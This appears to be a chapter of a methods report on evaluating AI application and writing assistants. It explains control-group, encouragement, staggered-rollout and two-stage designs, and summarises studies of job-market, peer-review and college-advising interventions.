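A control group with no AI is becoming hard to arrange. METR (2026), an AI evaluation nonprofit, had this problem in a study of 57 experienced programmers. They proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. A growing number of programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some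 tasks to avoid doing them without AI, so the study lacked the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Among new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI, but METR believes the true saving was probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence of the size. Trials with job or college applicants could have the same problem, because those who rely on a chatbot to write in a second language would have good reason to refuse to take part.

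People who agree to go without AI may use it anyway. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, the experiment randomly assigned 1,008 to a complete ban on language models and 912 to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. An AI-text detector classed 48% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban, and 35% under the looser policy. If the detector was right, reviewers used AI for about half of the reviews written under the ban.

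In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the looser policy. The survey covered reviewers at the conference generally, including those who had chosen their policy. Its 69-point gap is much larger than the detector's 13 points, which affects how to interpret the main result, that the two randomised groups gave the same papers almost identical scores. If the policies changed AI use by 69 points, AI probably has little influence on scores. If they changed it by only 13 points, the two groups behaved so similarly that even a fairly large influence would have been hard to see. The detector makes mistakes, and it cannot tell whether a reviewer used AI to understand a paper. The survey relies on people admitting to breaking a rule, and it excluded those the conference had caught.

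Usual access is normally the right comparison for a college or agency considering offering an assistant. Applicants will keep using ChatGPT or something similar whatever the organisation decides, so it needs to know what its own assistant would add. The evaluator should record which tools the control group uses and how often, because a result from a year when few applicants used chatbots may not hold once most of them do.

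A trial that compares only rival tools can rank them without showing whether any of them is better than no tool. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes an experiment in France in 2022 in which 18,947 jobseekers received emails recommending vacancies. The experiment randomly assigned which algorithm chose the vacancies, but everyone received recommendations, so it could not show whether they were better than none. A second experiment in 2023 added the score that the public employment service already used. That score left 15% of jobseekers with no recommendations and about half with fewer than the planned ten, which ruled out comparing it with the algorithms across the full sample.

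### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Many people who are offered an assistant never open it. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. *Better Together* (2025) shows how large the gap between offer and use can be, although it tested an employer's tool and not an application assistant. It randomly assigned 25,536 job applicants to a process that included an AI interview, and only 25% of them completed the interview. The other 19,133 stayed in the treatment group for the analysis. Dropping them would have brought back selection bias, because the people willing to complete an AI interview may have been keener or better prepared than the control group as a whole.

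The intention-to-treat effect is the right figure for deciding whether to offer an assistant, since a real offer would also go to people who ignore it. It is less informative about how much the assistant helps people who use it. To estimate that, the evaluator also needs to know how much the offer changed use.

Suppose that 60% of the people offered an assistant use a tool of this kind, and 20% of the control group find one on their own. In the offered group 52% succeed, and in the control group 50%, so the intention-to-treat effect is 2 percentage points. The people in each group fall into three types:

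| Type of person | Share | Uses it if offered | Uses it if not offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Uses it only because of the offer | 40% | Yes | No |
| Would not use it either way | 40% | No | No |

If the offer matters only because it leads people to use the tool, it changes nothing for the 20% who would use one anyway or the 40% who never would. The whole 2-point difference must then come from the 40% whose use changed, and their average gain is 2 ÷ 0.40, or 5 points. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, 400 more people use the tool and 20 more succeed, which is one extra success for every 20 extra users. In general:

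effect on those whose use changed = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in use

Economists call these people compliers and the result a complier effect or local average treatment effect. Dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2.5, so a margin of error of 2 points becomes 5 or more. This is why the Bob Emploi trial could rule out a small average gain from its invitations but could not rule out a larger one among those who responded.

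The calculation depends on three assumptions. The offer must be made at random. It must also clearly change how many applicants use the assistant, because the calculation divides by that change, and dividing by a number close to zero gives unstable results. Finally, the offer must affect the outcome only through use of the assistant. Suppose the email that announces the assistant also mentions the application deadline, and this reminder alone raises the success rate by 1 point. The assistant then accounts for only 1 point of the difference between the groups, and the effect of using it is 2.5 points rather than 5.

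A less obvious version of this problem is likely to be common with application assistants. The 20% of controls who use "such a tool" may be using a general chatbot, while their counterparts in the offered group switch to the new assistant. Both count as users, so the formula assumes that the offer had no effect on people who would have used a tool anyway. If switching raised their chance of success by 4 points, it would account for 0.8 of the 2-point difference. That leaves 1.2 points for the 40% who started using a tool because of the offer, or 3 points each. Recording which tool people used, and how much, would at least reveal the problem.

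The formula also assumes that the offer doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot. Some applicants who would have used one on their own might decide not to if an official email makes them wonder whether a college would object. The formula further assumes that one person's offer doesn't affect anyone else's result, which is doubtful when applicants compete for the same places.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 5-point gain applies only to people whom this offer persuaded to use a tool. The gain may be larger or smaller for people who had already found one, or who would use one only with in-person help.

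The Freelancer study estimates both the effect of having access to the cover-letter tool and the effect of using it. Access made letters match job descriptions more closely by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how much letters normally vary), and use did so by 1.31. The ratio of the two implies that access changed how workers wrote about 12% of their letters. Access came with the more expensive membership plans rather than being assigned at random, and workers on those plans had been sending about 19 bids per active week, against 2 for the others. Cui and colleagues therefore compared changes over time in the two groups, which assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, and workers in both groups could pay for it. The evidence that closer matching led to more work is weak. The study estimated that access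 raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5% in relative terms, but this result did not hold up in further checks.

### Randomised encouragement

Sometimes an evaluator cannot withhold the assistant from anyone, because it is already public or because rules forbid withholding it. In a randomised encouragement design, everyone can use the assistant, but a randomly chosen group is also encouraged to, for example with a reminder or a demonstration. The invitations to Bob Emploi worked this way. The intention-to-treat effect is then the effect of the encouragement, and the formula above can convert it into an estimate of the effect of using the assistant.

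Gallegos (2026) gives a clear example in *Guidance Over Adoption*, though the assistant helped students prepare for exams rather than apply for anything. It was a version of ChatGPT set up with materials from an econometrics course at a university in Chile. University rules prevented Gallegos from restricting access, so all students could use it through the course website. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third received three emails that introduced the assistant and showed how to use it.

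The analysis covered 303 students. In the control group, 66% knew about the assistant and 51% had used it. The emails raised awareness by 21 percentage points and use by 11, but midterm scores rose by only 0.7 points out of 100, with a margin of error of about 4. Gallegos concludes that getting more students to use the tool is not enough to improve learning. The trial is weak evidence for this because the emails had little effect on use. Dividing the score increase by the 11-point change in use gives an estimated gain of about 7 points for each student whose use changed, with a margin of error of at least 37. The assistant could have helped those students a great deal, or harmed them, without the trial detecting it.

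A second trial in the same course tested advice on how to use the assistant. Before the final exam, about half the students received emails encouraging them to treat it as a tutor, work through problems step by step and check its answers. Final exam scores rose by 3.5 points, and the pass rate rose by 13 points from 65%. Use of the course assistant rose by 11 points, as in the first trial. Use of AI in general did not change, since 95% of the control group already used some AI tool to study.

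The emails in this second trial clearly raised exam scores in some way besides getting more people to use the assistant, probably by changing how existing users worked. If the emails had only encouraged use, dividing the 3.5-point gain by the 11-percentage-point rise in use would mean that the assistant raised each new user's score by 32 points on a 100-point exam, which is implausible. Gallegos instead estimates the effect of receiving the guidance, which is about 6 points. For application assistants, this suggests that an encouragement email should say little beyond what the tool is and where to find it, unless the evaluator also wants to test the advice.

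### Waiting lists and staggered rollouts

If an organisation wants everyone to have the assistant eventually but cannot serve them all at once, it can randomise the order in which people get it. Those still on the waiting list act as the control group. Participants may find waiting easier to accept than a permanent refusal. This design works better for food benefits, which people may be able to apply for in any month, than for students, who may have missed that year's deadlines if they get the assistant in March. A waiting list also changes behaviour if people put off applying until help arrives. The control group then does worse than it would have done without the trial, which makes the assistant look better than it is. The control group disappears once everyone has the assistant, so the trial can't measure later outcomes such as degrees unless the waiting period is long.

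In a staggered rollout, offices or schools adopt the assistant in random order, and those still waiting serve as the control group. Suppose three of 12 benefits offices adopt it at the start of each quarter. In the second quarter, six offices have it and six do not, so the evaluator can compare their rates of correct payment. By the fourth quarter, all 12 have it and no control group remains. The evaluator should compare offices within the same quarter, because a change in the rules or a rise in unemployment could alter every office's results from one quarter to the next. The number of offices matters as well as the number of applicants, because applicants at the same office are all affected by its staff and habits.

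Staggering becomes more useful when counsellors or caseworkers use the assistant for one client after another, because their behaviour may change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. The immediate effect is the effect of using the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change once people are used to it, and the two add up to the total effect of having the tool throughout. A caseworker's share of correct decisions might rise by 6 points at first, then fall by 4 as they start accepting suggestions without checking. If a trial measured only the net gain of 2 points, the agency might drop a good tool when it should have changed how staff used it. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, the difference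 between people who had the tool and then lost it and those who never had it. It could be positive if people learned from the tool, or negative if their own skills declined.

To separate these effects, they propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest either start or stop at staggered times. Comparing new starters with people who have never had the tool, for example, measures the immediate effect. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic help they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over time. Their formal results cover only tools that give a single recommendation and stay the same throughout the trial, which excludes most language-model assistants, but they argue the same concerns apply.

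The concern applies in Colorado, where the adjudicators switched conditions every week. If the tool taught them to ask better questions, they would have kept asking them in the weeks without it, and the comparison would understate the tool's benefit. Only the first week is free of this problem, and with eight adjudicators handling ten claims each, it can account for at most 80 of the 788 drafts.

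## When places are limited: individual gains and effects on everyone

A control group shows what would have happened without the assistant only if the assistant doesn't affect the control group, and it often does when applicants compete for limited places. Suppose a college has 100 places and 1,000 equally good applicants. A lottery gives 500 of them an assistant, and the college admits 60 of those 500 and 40 of the others. The admission rates are 12% and 8%, a gain of 4 percentage points, and the developer could truthfully say that its users were one and a half times as likely to get in. But if all 1,000 applicants had the assistant, the college would still admit 100 of them, or 10%, the same rate as if none had it.

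Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Without the assistant, 10% of each group would have got in. With it, the rate rose to 12% for users and fell to 8% for non-users, because ten more users took places that would have gone to non-users. The 4-point gap between the groups overstates the assistant's benefit, since half of it is harm to non-users.

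The size of the gap also depends on how many people have the assistant. The table assumes that an applicant with the assistant is always 1.5 times as likely to get a place as one without it.

| Applicants with the assistant | Admitted with it | Admitted without it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Half | 12% | 8% | 4 |
| Nine in ten | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.4 |
| Everyone | 10% | 6.7%, for anyone who gave it up | 3.3 |

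The first user gains 5 points. Once everyone has the assistant, nobody is better off than at the start, but anyone who stops using it drops to 6.7%. Applicants can therefore have a strong reason to use a tool that doesn't help applicants as a whole.

### Capped places and open-ended benefits

SNAP, the American food benefit, pays every household that qualifies and applies, so when an assistant helps one more eligible household get it, nobody else loses theirs. An ordinary trial therefore gives a fair estimate of what would happen if everyone had the assistant. The main risk is congestion, since all households may wait longer if applications double and staffing stays the same. By contrast, funding for American housing vouchers runs out long before every eligible household has one, so help with an application mostly changes who gets a voucher.

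Selective colleges fill a fixed number of places, while many community colleges admit almost anyone who applies. An employer with one vacancy can hire only one person, but some employers hire nobody because no applicant looks right. Clearer applications might make that less common.

Interference can also make an assistant look worse than it is. If a student who has the assistant forwards its list of deadlines to classmates in the control group, those classmates do better too, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

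### A résumé trial with 480,948 jobseekers

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the largest experiment on help with application writing. The experiment randomised 480,948 people who began registering on an online marketplace for freelance work in June and July 2021. For half of them, software underlined likely errors and awkward phrases and suggested replacements as they filled in the profile that serves as their résumé. Unlike a language-model assistant, the software could not write a paragraph or answer a question.

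More than half of these people never finished registering. The main analysis covers the 194,700 whose profiles the platform approved and who had written something in them. Leaving people out after randomisation can bring back selection bias, but the platform approved about 41% of each group, and the results for the full sample were similar.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in the first month | 3.09% | 3.34% |
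| Applications sent | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| Average hourly pay in jobs won | $17.25 | $19.01 |
| Employers' private rating (out of 10) | 8.63 | 8.56 |
| Hired again by the same employer | 7.9% | 7.6% |

Résumés in the helped group had 5% fewer errors. The chance of being hired rose by 0.25 percentage points, or 8% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Among jobseekers who were hired, pay was 10% higher in the helped group, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Jobseekers with help did not ask for more money and rarely bargained, so Wiles and colleagues think the higher pay reflects a change in who got hired. The other differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

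Two theories could explain why better writing gets people hired. On the signalling view, employers treat good writing as evidence of a careful and able worker. Software that corrects everyone's mistakes would remove this evidence, so employers would hire some weaker workers and later be disappointed. On the clarity view, good writing just makes the facts in a résumé easier to take in, so the software would help employers notice good workers they would have overlooked. Both views predict that people who get help will be hired more often, but only the signalling view predicts that employers will be disappointed.

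Employers paid the helped group more, gave it at least as many hours and still rated its work about as highly. Wiles and colleagues therefore favour the clarity view. In the published version (2025), they call writing an imperfect signal of ability but still conclude that clearer writing helps employers judge ability.

The ratings are a weaker test than they seem, because most people in the helped group who found work would have found it anyway. With an 8% rise in hiring, only about 7% of the group's hires were extra. If employers had rated every extra worker 2.4 points lower, a full standard deviation, the group's average would have fallen by only about 0.18 points. The measured fall was 0.08 points with a margin of error of 0.16, so the data are compatible with extra hires who were that much worse. In Wiles and colleagues' simulation, fewer than 10% of the estimates were that low. The evidence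 favours the clarity view but doesn't settle the matter.

Under the clarity view, too, some workers can lose. In the model that Wiles and colleagues use to explain it, employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce, and a clear résumé reveals that a good worker is good. Suppose 50 workers produce $20 an hour and 50 produce $10. If 20 of the good workers write clear résumés, those 20 earn $20. Employers cannot tell the other 80 apart, so they pay each of them the average, $13.75. If software then helps 20 more good workers write clearly, their pay rises to $20, but pay for the remaining 60 falls to $11.67 because fewer of them are good. Total pay is $1,500 an hour in both cases.

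The help produced about 240 extra hires among roughly 97,500 people, but Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else. They expect this crowding out to be small, because the newcomers in the trial compete with established freelancers. They also suggest that it might be welcome if it falls on established workers, since newcomers find it hard to win a first job. Competition with established freelancers is a good reason to trust the comparison between the two groups of newcomers, but it gives no reason to think that total hiring rose.

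### What changed on Freelancer.com

Cui and colleagues could observe more of the market in their study of Freelancer.com's cover-letter tool. The November 2026 version covers 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs over eight months of 2023, or about 51 bids per job. They compared changes over time among workers with and without access to the tool (a difference-in-differences design). They found a clear rise in tailoring (the match between letter and job description) and a much less certain rise in callbacks (messages from an employer to a bidder).

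Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any change common to both groups, including harm. Suppose the tool makes employers trust all letters less, and callbacks fall from 8% for everyone to 6% for workers without the tool and 6.4% for workers with it. The method gives a gain of 0.4 percentage points, although everyone is worse off. Cui and colleagues recognise this and describe their estimate as the effect of having access in a market that the tool has already changed, plus any difference in how that market-wide change affected the two groups. They argue that this difference was probably small, because both groups had written similarly tailored letters and won work at similar rates before the launch.

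They therefore also examined employers' behaviour. Before the launch, better-tailored letters drew more callbacks. Afterwards this link was 52% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link to callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters seem to have lost part of the benefit, although some of them may have used ChatGPT instead. The change was larger among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, perhaps because they remembered what applications used to look like.

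Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to produce with AI. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, the group that the résumé software had helped.

The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and finished work stayed about the same, as did bids and pay. We would expect this if the tool mainly affected which worker got each job. Cui and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. It is a simple before-and-after comparison covering only five months of use, so it could miss small or slow changes.

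Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, followed coding jobs on the same platform from January 2021 to July 2024. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. Nearly all of that fall came from the increase in applications, because employers filled about the same share of jobs as before.

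Applicants as a group may not even have saved time. The average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 minutes after, but each job received more applications. Multiplying the average time by the number of applications gives a total of about 43 minutes per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after. These totals are rough because the platform's click data cover only some of the applications.

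Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations describing how people make decisions, to study what would happen if written applications stopped being informative. In the model, more able workers find it easier to write a proposal that engages with the job, so a well-tailored proposal is evidence of ability. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then used it to simulate a situation in which proposals gave no information about ability.

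Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The share of jobs filled fell only slightly, from 40.9% to 40.2%. Average pay fell by 5%, partly because workers who could no longer stand out by their writing had to compete by charging less. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. A study that counted only hires would have found almost no effect, even though many of the jobs went to different people.

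The simulation describes an extreme case, because employers on the platform still gave writing some weight after March 2024. In the data from that period, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $15, compared with $26 before ChatGPT. The model also estimates workers' "ability" from their bids and the time they spent on proposals, rather than measuring their skill directly.

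The results may differ from those of the résumé trial because the two tools changed different things. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued proposals that showed the worker had read and understood the job. Galdin and Silbert could not detect that employers would pay more for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. A tool that writes the letter from the job description can remove the evidence of effort that a grammar checker leaves in place.

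### When help makes applicants harder to tell apart

Whether an assistant makes selection better or worse depends partly on who gains most from it. Cui and colleagues found that access to the tool on Freelancer.com improved tailoring less for workers who had already written well-tailored letters. The gain was about half the usual size for a worker one standard deviation above average.

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities. Each student wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group watched a short guide to writing prompts and could use the free version of ChatGPT available in spring 2024. The other students watched a guide to LinkedIn and had no chatbot. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without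 knowing about the two groups.

ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, a borderline statistically significant result. The gain was about 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the grade range and smaller near the top. Openings and closings improved most. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation, but neither improved detectably, even though 73% of the students whose chats the researchers analysed had requested text for the motivation part of the letter. Letters written with ChatGPT contained 37% fewer language errors but used longer words, which made them harder to read.

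Recruiters also rated how likely they were to invite each applicant to an interview, and ChatGPT made no detectable difference to these ratings. The sample is too small to support Abbas Nejad and colleagues' conclusion that AI does not change which applicants and employers end up together, because the margin of error runs from a 27% cut in the odds of a higher interview rating to more than a doubling. The recruiters also rated each application separately and had no fixed number of interviews to offer, so one student's better letter did not have to reduce another student's chance of an invitation.

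In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT's help, while others knew only that some had been. Knowing made no difference on average, but informed recruiters gave better grades to strong letters written without AI and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Recruiters who were not told which letters were AI-assisted could not identify them better than chance. Abbas Nejad and colleagues put the results into a model of the job market and estimated that AI use by applicants could reduce the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%.

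Weaker applicants do not always gain most, however. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) explains why this matters with a model in which the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, the writer's expertise, the boost from AI and chance. Employers want expertise but see only the total. For example, an expert's letter might score 8 without AI and a novice's 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, they score 9 and 8, and a little bad luck could reverse the order. If both were writing in a second language, the expert might score 5 without AI and the novice 4. If AI then adds 3 points for the expert, who has more to say, and 1 for the novice, they score 8 and 5, and employers can tell them apart more easily than before.

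Cowgill and colleagues tested this by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. They knew each writer's real experience, so they could check how accurately employers and investors had judged it. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% overall, but judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries became more accurate. Evaluators also wanted more evidence from costlier sources, such as background checks, when writers could use ChatGPT. If applicants have to supply that evidence, an assistant that saves them an hour on the letter could add work later.

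### Randomising how many people get help

Researchers can measure an assistant's effect on everyone, including people who don't get it, with a two-stage (or two-step) design. They first randomly choose what share of applicants in each city gets help, then randomly choose which applicants get it. Cities where nobody gets help show what would have happened without the assistant. Researchers can compare applicants there with those left out in cities where only some get help, to see how the assistant affects people who don't get it.

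These invented figures give the share of jobseekers who find work:

| Share of jobseekers in the city with help | People with help | People without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% |
| 100% | 31% | – |

An ordinary trial in the 50% cities would find a 5-point gain in employment. But 2 of those points arise because people without help there do worse than people in the 0% cities. Giving help to everyone raises employment by only 1 point, based on a comparison of the 100% and 0% cities.

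Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test strengthened job-placement counselling for young, educated jobseekers in France. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers would be assigned to the programme.

After eight months, jobseekers in the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those outside it. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains did not last and seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who did not get the counselling. This effect was worse where jobs were scarce and where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme appeared to have very little net benefit. With only a single lottery in each city, the researchers would have measured the early gain but missed much of the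 harm to other jobseekers.

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) ran a two-stage trial of something closer to an application assistant. They gave unemployed people an online dashboard that showed information about vacancies and suggested occupations to consider, and they varied the share of jobseekers who got it by region. Where fewer than half of jobseekers had the advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5%. The researchers warn on the project's web page that advising all jobseekers can undermine these gains by increasing competition for the same vacancies. Based on application data, they believe the advice worked by changing which occupations people competed in. Such competition is a particular concern for assistants, because a popular one might send thousands of users to the same few employers.

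The main comparison is between cities, so adding more people in each city improves precision much less than adding more cities. Even with 235 labour markets, Crépon and colleagues had an average of only 47 for each of the five shares. The design also assumes that the cities are fairly separate. That is reasonable for shop or restaurant jobs, which people mostly look for near home, but not for selective colleges, where an applicant from Ohio may compete with one from Texas. If such a college always fills its places, the assistant cannot raise the total it admits, and no trial is needed to show this. It is more useful to study what happens to the people it turns away, who may take places at other colleges and displace applicants there.

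### Better matches and fairer chances

An assistant can still do some good when it cannot create places. Suppose 70 of the 100 students a college admits usually graduate. If the assistant makes applications clearer, and this helps the college choose students who suit it better, 75 might graduate with no increase in places.

An evaluator could test whether the assistant improves matching overall by comparing all successful applicants in places where everyone has it with those in places where nobody does. For colleges, the evidence would be a higher graduation rate among all the students admitted. For jobs, it would be more people still in work after six months, higher ratings from employers, or fewer unfilled vacancies. Comparing users with non-users in the same market would not be enough, since the users might have taken the best matches from the others. The count also has to include people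 who ended up elsewhere, because a rise in graduates at one college may be offset by a fall at another.

The evidence on matching is mixed. In the résumé trial, the software seems to have got more newcomers hired without lowering the quality of their work. Galdin and Silbert's simulation and the Dutch model suggest small overall losses when AI writes the letters, although both results depend heavily on the models' assumptions. No trial has yet compared whole markets with and without a language-model assistant and followed the people hired.

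Fairness is a separate reason to offer help. Applicants whose families can pay for an admissions coach may have an advantage over equally good applicants whose families cannot. Suppose a college admits 12% of applicants who have a coach and 8% of an equal number who have the same grades but no coach. If a free assistant brings both rates to 10%, the college admits the same number of applicants, but the result is fairer. To test for this effect, an evaluator would check whether the gap in admission rates between richer and poorer applicants with similar records is smaller where the assistant is available.

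Helping weaker writers is not enough to produce this result. The résumé software reduced errors more for jobseekers from countries where English is not the main language, but their chance of being hired rose by 8.4%, about the same proportion as the 7.4% rise for jobseekers from English-speaking countries. Those from English-speaking countries were already about twice as likely to be hired, so their gain in percentage points was probably larger, and the gap in hiring may have widened slightly even though the gap in writing quality narrowed.

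Uneven use can have the same effect. In ZipRecruiter's survey, people with graduate degrees were much more likely to use AI in their job search than those with only a high school diploma. A free assistant open to everyone could therefore give the most help to people who already do best. Evaluators should break down the effect of offering the assistant by income group.

An organisation might avoid this by offering the assistant only to applicants with little other help. It then wants some displacement, with places moving from applicants with more support to those with less. But if students at one poor high school get the assistant and win places that would have gone to students at another poor high school, the college's admissions are no fairer than before. To check who lost places, the evaluator needs the college's records for all its applicants, including those outside the trial.

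## Comparing an assistant with human counsellors

A school or agency that can afford an assistant could often spend the money on people instead, so it needs to know how the two compare. The answer depends on which people it would hire, because a counsellor with hundreds of students gives each one far less help than an adviser with fifty. An assistant might match the counsellor but fall far short of the adviser.

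### Which counsellor?

American public schools had one counsellor for every 371 students in 2024–25, according to the American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026), which recommends one for every 250. High schools have fewer students per counsellor, roughly 195 to 224, in the 35 states that report them separately.

*Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students* (Barr and Castleman, 2025) cites older figures of about 300 students per high school counsellor and less than 19% of working time spent on college counselling. If a counsellor works 180 eight-hour days a year, that comes to less than 55 minutes per student, though final-year students presumably get more than the average.

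Bottom Line, a nonprofit that advises students from low-income families, gives each full-time adviser 50 to 60 students. All its advisers have a college degree, but only 17% have a master's, and their median age is 26. They have far more time for each student than a school counsellor does, though not necessarily more training. Richer families can pay a private consultant, whose hours and fee depend on the contract.

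| | Students per counsellor | Time on college advice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| School counsellor | 195–224 in high schools | Under an hour per student a year | Part of the school's budget |
| Bottom Line adviser | 50–60 | 10–15 hours per student before college | $2,145 per student offered help |
| Private consultant | Varies | Set by contract | Paid by the family |

An evaluation that compares an assistant with "a human counsellor" therefore has to report the counsellors' caseload, training and hours.

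### Minutes with a chatbot and minutes with a person

Because counsellors' time is scarce, a chatbot may be judged by how much time students spend with it. Urban Assembly's *Expanding Advising Capacity Through AI* (2026) does this for CounselorGPT, an advising chatbot used in the organisation's network of schools. Students used it for about 20 minutes a week, while Urban Assembly puts the national average for traditional advising at 41 minutes a year. Counting chatbot use as advising, Urban Assembly concludes that advising time rose more than 25-fold.

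That figure assumes that students keep up the pace for all 52 weeks of the year, including holidays (20 × 52 = 1,040 minutes, or 25 times 41). Over a 36-week school year, the ratio would be about 18. In the eight weeks that Urban Assembly observed, students averaged 160 minutes, about four times the annual figure of 41 minutes. At that average, the total of 600 hours would correspond to about 225 students, but Urban Assembly gives no student count. It also had no control group. Since 71% of use took place in school hours, much of it may reflect the timetable rather than students' enthusiasm.

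Even a correct ratio would compare two different things. In an experiment described below, a language model produced about 129 words for each minute of conversation and a human adviser about 12, yet the people they advised made similar decisions. People also use the two for different purposes. For example, a student might ask an AI counsellor what teachers earn, but ask a person "Am I patient enough to teach?" The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) studied students who could ask about teaching careers through an AI counsellor called Kai or through human counsellors. Factual questions made up 62.6% of the questions students asked Kai and 25.8% of those they asked human counsellors.

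Spending twenty minutes looking up salaries can be useful, but it doesn't replace the same time spent on the second question. Urban Assembly calls its first 60 days "a proof of concept, not a proof of impact" and plans to study whether more minutes lead to better enrolment.

### The Bottom Line trial

The best evidence of what a good human adviser can achieve comes from a trial of Bottom Line, the intensive advising programme mentioned earlier for its effect on degrees. The trial did not involve a language model.

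Students applied in their second-to-last year of high school. They were eligible if their family income was below twice the federal poverty line and their grade point average was at least 2.5. A lottery decided which of 2,422 eligible applicants in Boston, Worcester and New York were offered advising. The others got nothing from Bottom Line, but 44% of the control group already had help from another college access organisation. The trial therefore compared intensive advising with the usual help, which was widely available in these cities.

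Advisers met each student for an hour every three or four weeks during the final year of high school. They helped students choose colleges with a good balance of quality and cost, complete the applications and financial aid forms, and compare the offers. About 43% of the students offered advising then enrolled at one of Bottom Line's target colleges, where they could keep an adviser on campus for up to six years.

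Barr and Castleman traced all the students through the National Student Clearinghouse, a database that covers about 97% of American college enrolments. They did not have to find the students again years later, so nobody dropped out of the main analysis.

| Outcome | Control group | Change with the offer (points) | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college | 82.2% | +5.3 | ±3.3 |
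| Enrolled in a four-year college | 69.7% | +9.1 | ±3.9 |
| Enrolled in a college with an above-median graduation rate | 29.1% | +9.3 | ±3.9 |
| Bachelor's degree within four years of high school | 26.8% | +6.2 | ±3.9 |
| Within five years | 47.1% | +7.6 | ±4.3 |
| Within six years (first year group only) | 52.8% | +9.6 | ±5.3 |

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the trial, reports in its *Evidence Summary for Bottom Line* (2021) that five years after high school, about six years after the lottery, 55% of the students offered an adviser had a degree, against 47% of those not offered one. This difference is an intention-to-treat effect, but it is close to the effect of actually being advised, because 97% of the students offered an adviser had some contact with one.

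The gain was 7 to 8 points at each of the three sites, and Barr and Castleman found no clear sign that it depended on a few exceptional advisers. The gain may not extend to students with lower grades or to those who would not have applied to such a programme.

### Where the extra degrees came from

Barr and Castleman attribute about 70% of the gain to where students first enrolled. Before the lottery, every applicant had listed the colleges they were interested in. Between a third and two-thirds of students listed at least one that looked like a poor choice, depending on the definition, such as a college with a low graduation rate for someone with their grades. Advising seems to have helped students with the worst lists most. The effect on degrees was 3 to 4 points larger for each standard deviation by which a student's list was worse, although this result was only borderline statistically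 significant.

They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how much the offer would change each student's first college and chance of earning a degree, given their background. The students whose choice of college improved most also tended to see the largest increases in their chance of earning a degree.

Finally, Barr and Castleman estimated how much of the gain the change of college could explain. Going by the published figures, the offer raised the average graduation rate of students' first colleges by about 6 percentage points, and each of those points raised the chance of a degree by about 0.93 points. That explains 5.5 points of the 7.6-point gain, or 72%. When they also allowed for enrolment at a target college, where students could get continuing support, the share explained by college quality fell slightly, to 68%. Enrolment at a target college explained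 about 9%, which could easily be due to chance. They acknowledge that if advising also made the same students more confident or better organised, this method would wrongly attribute that part of the gain to the college.

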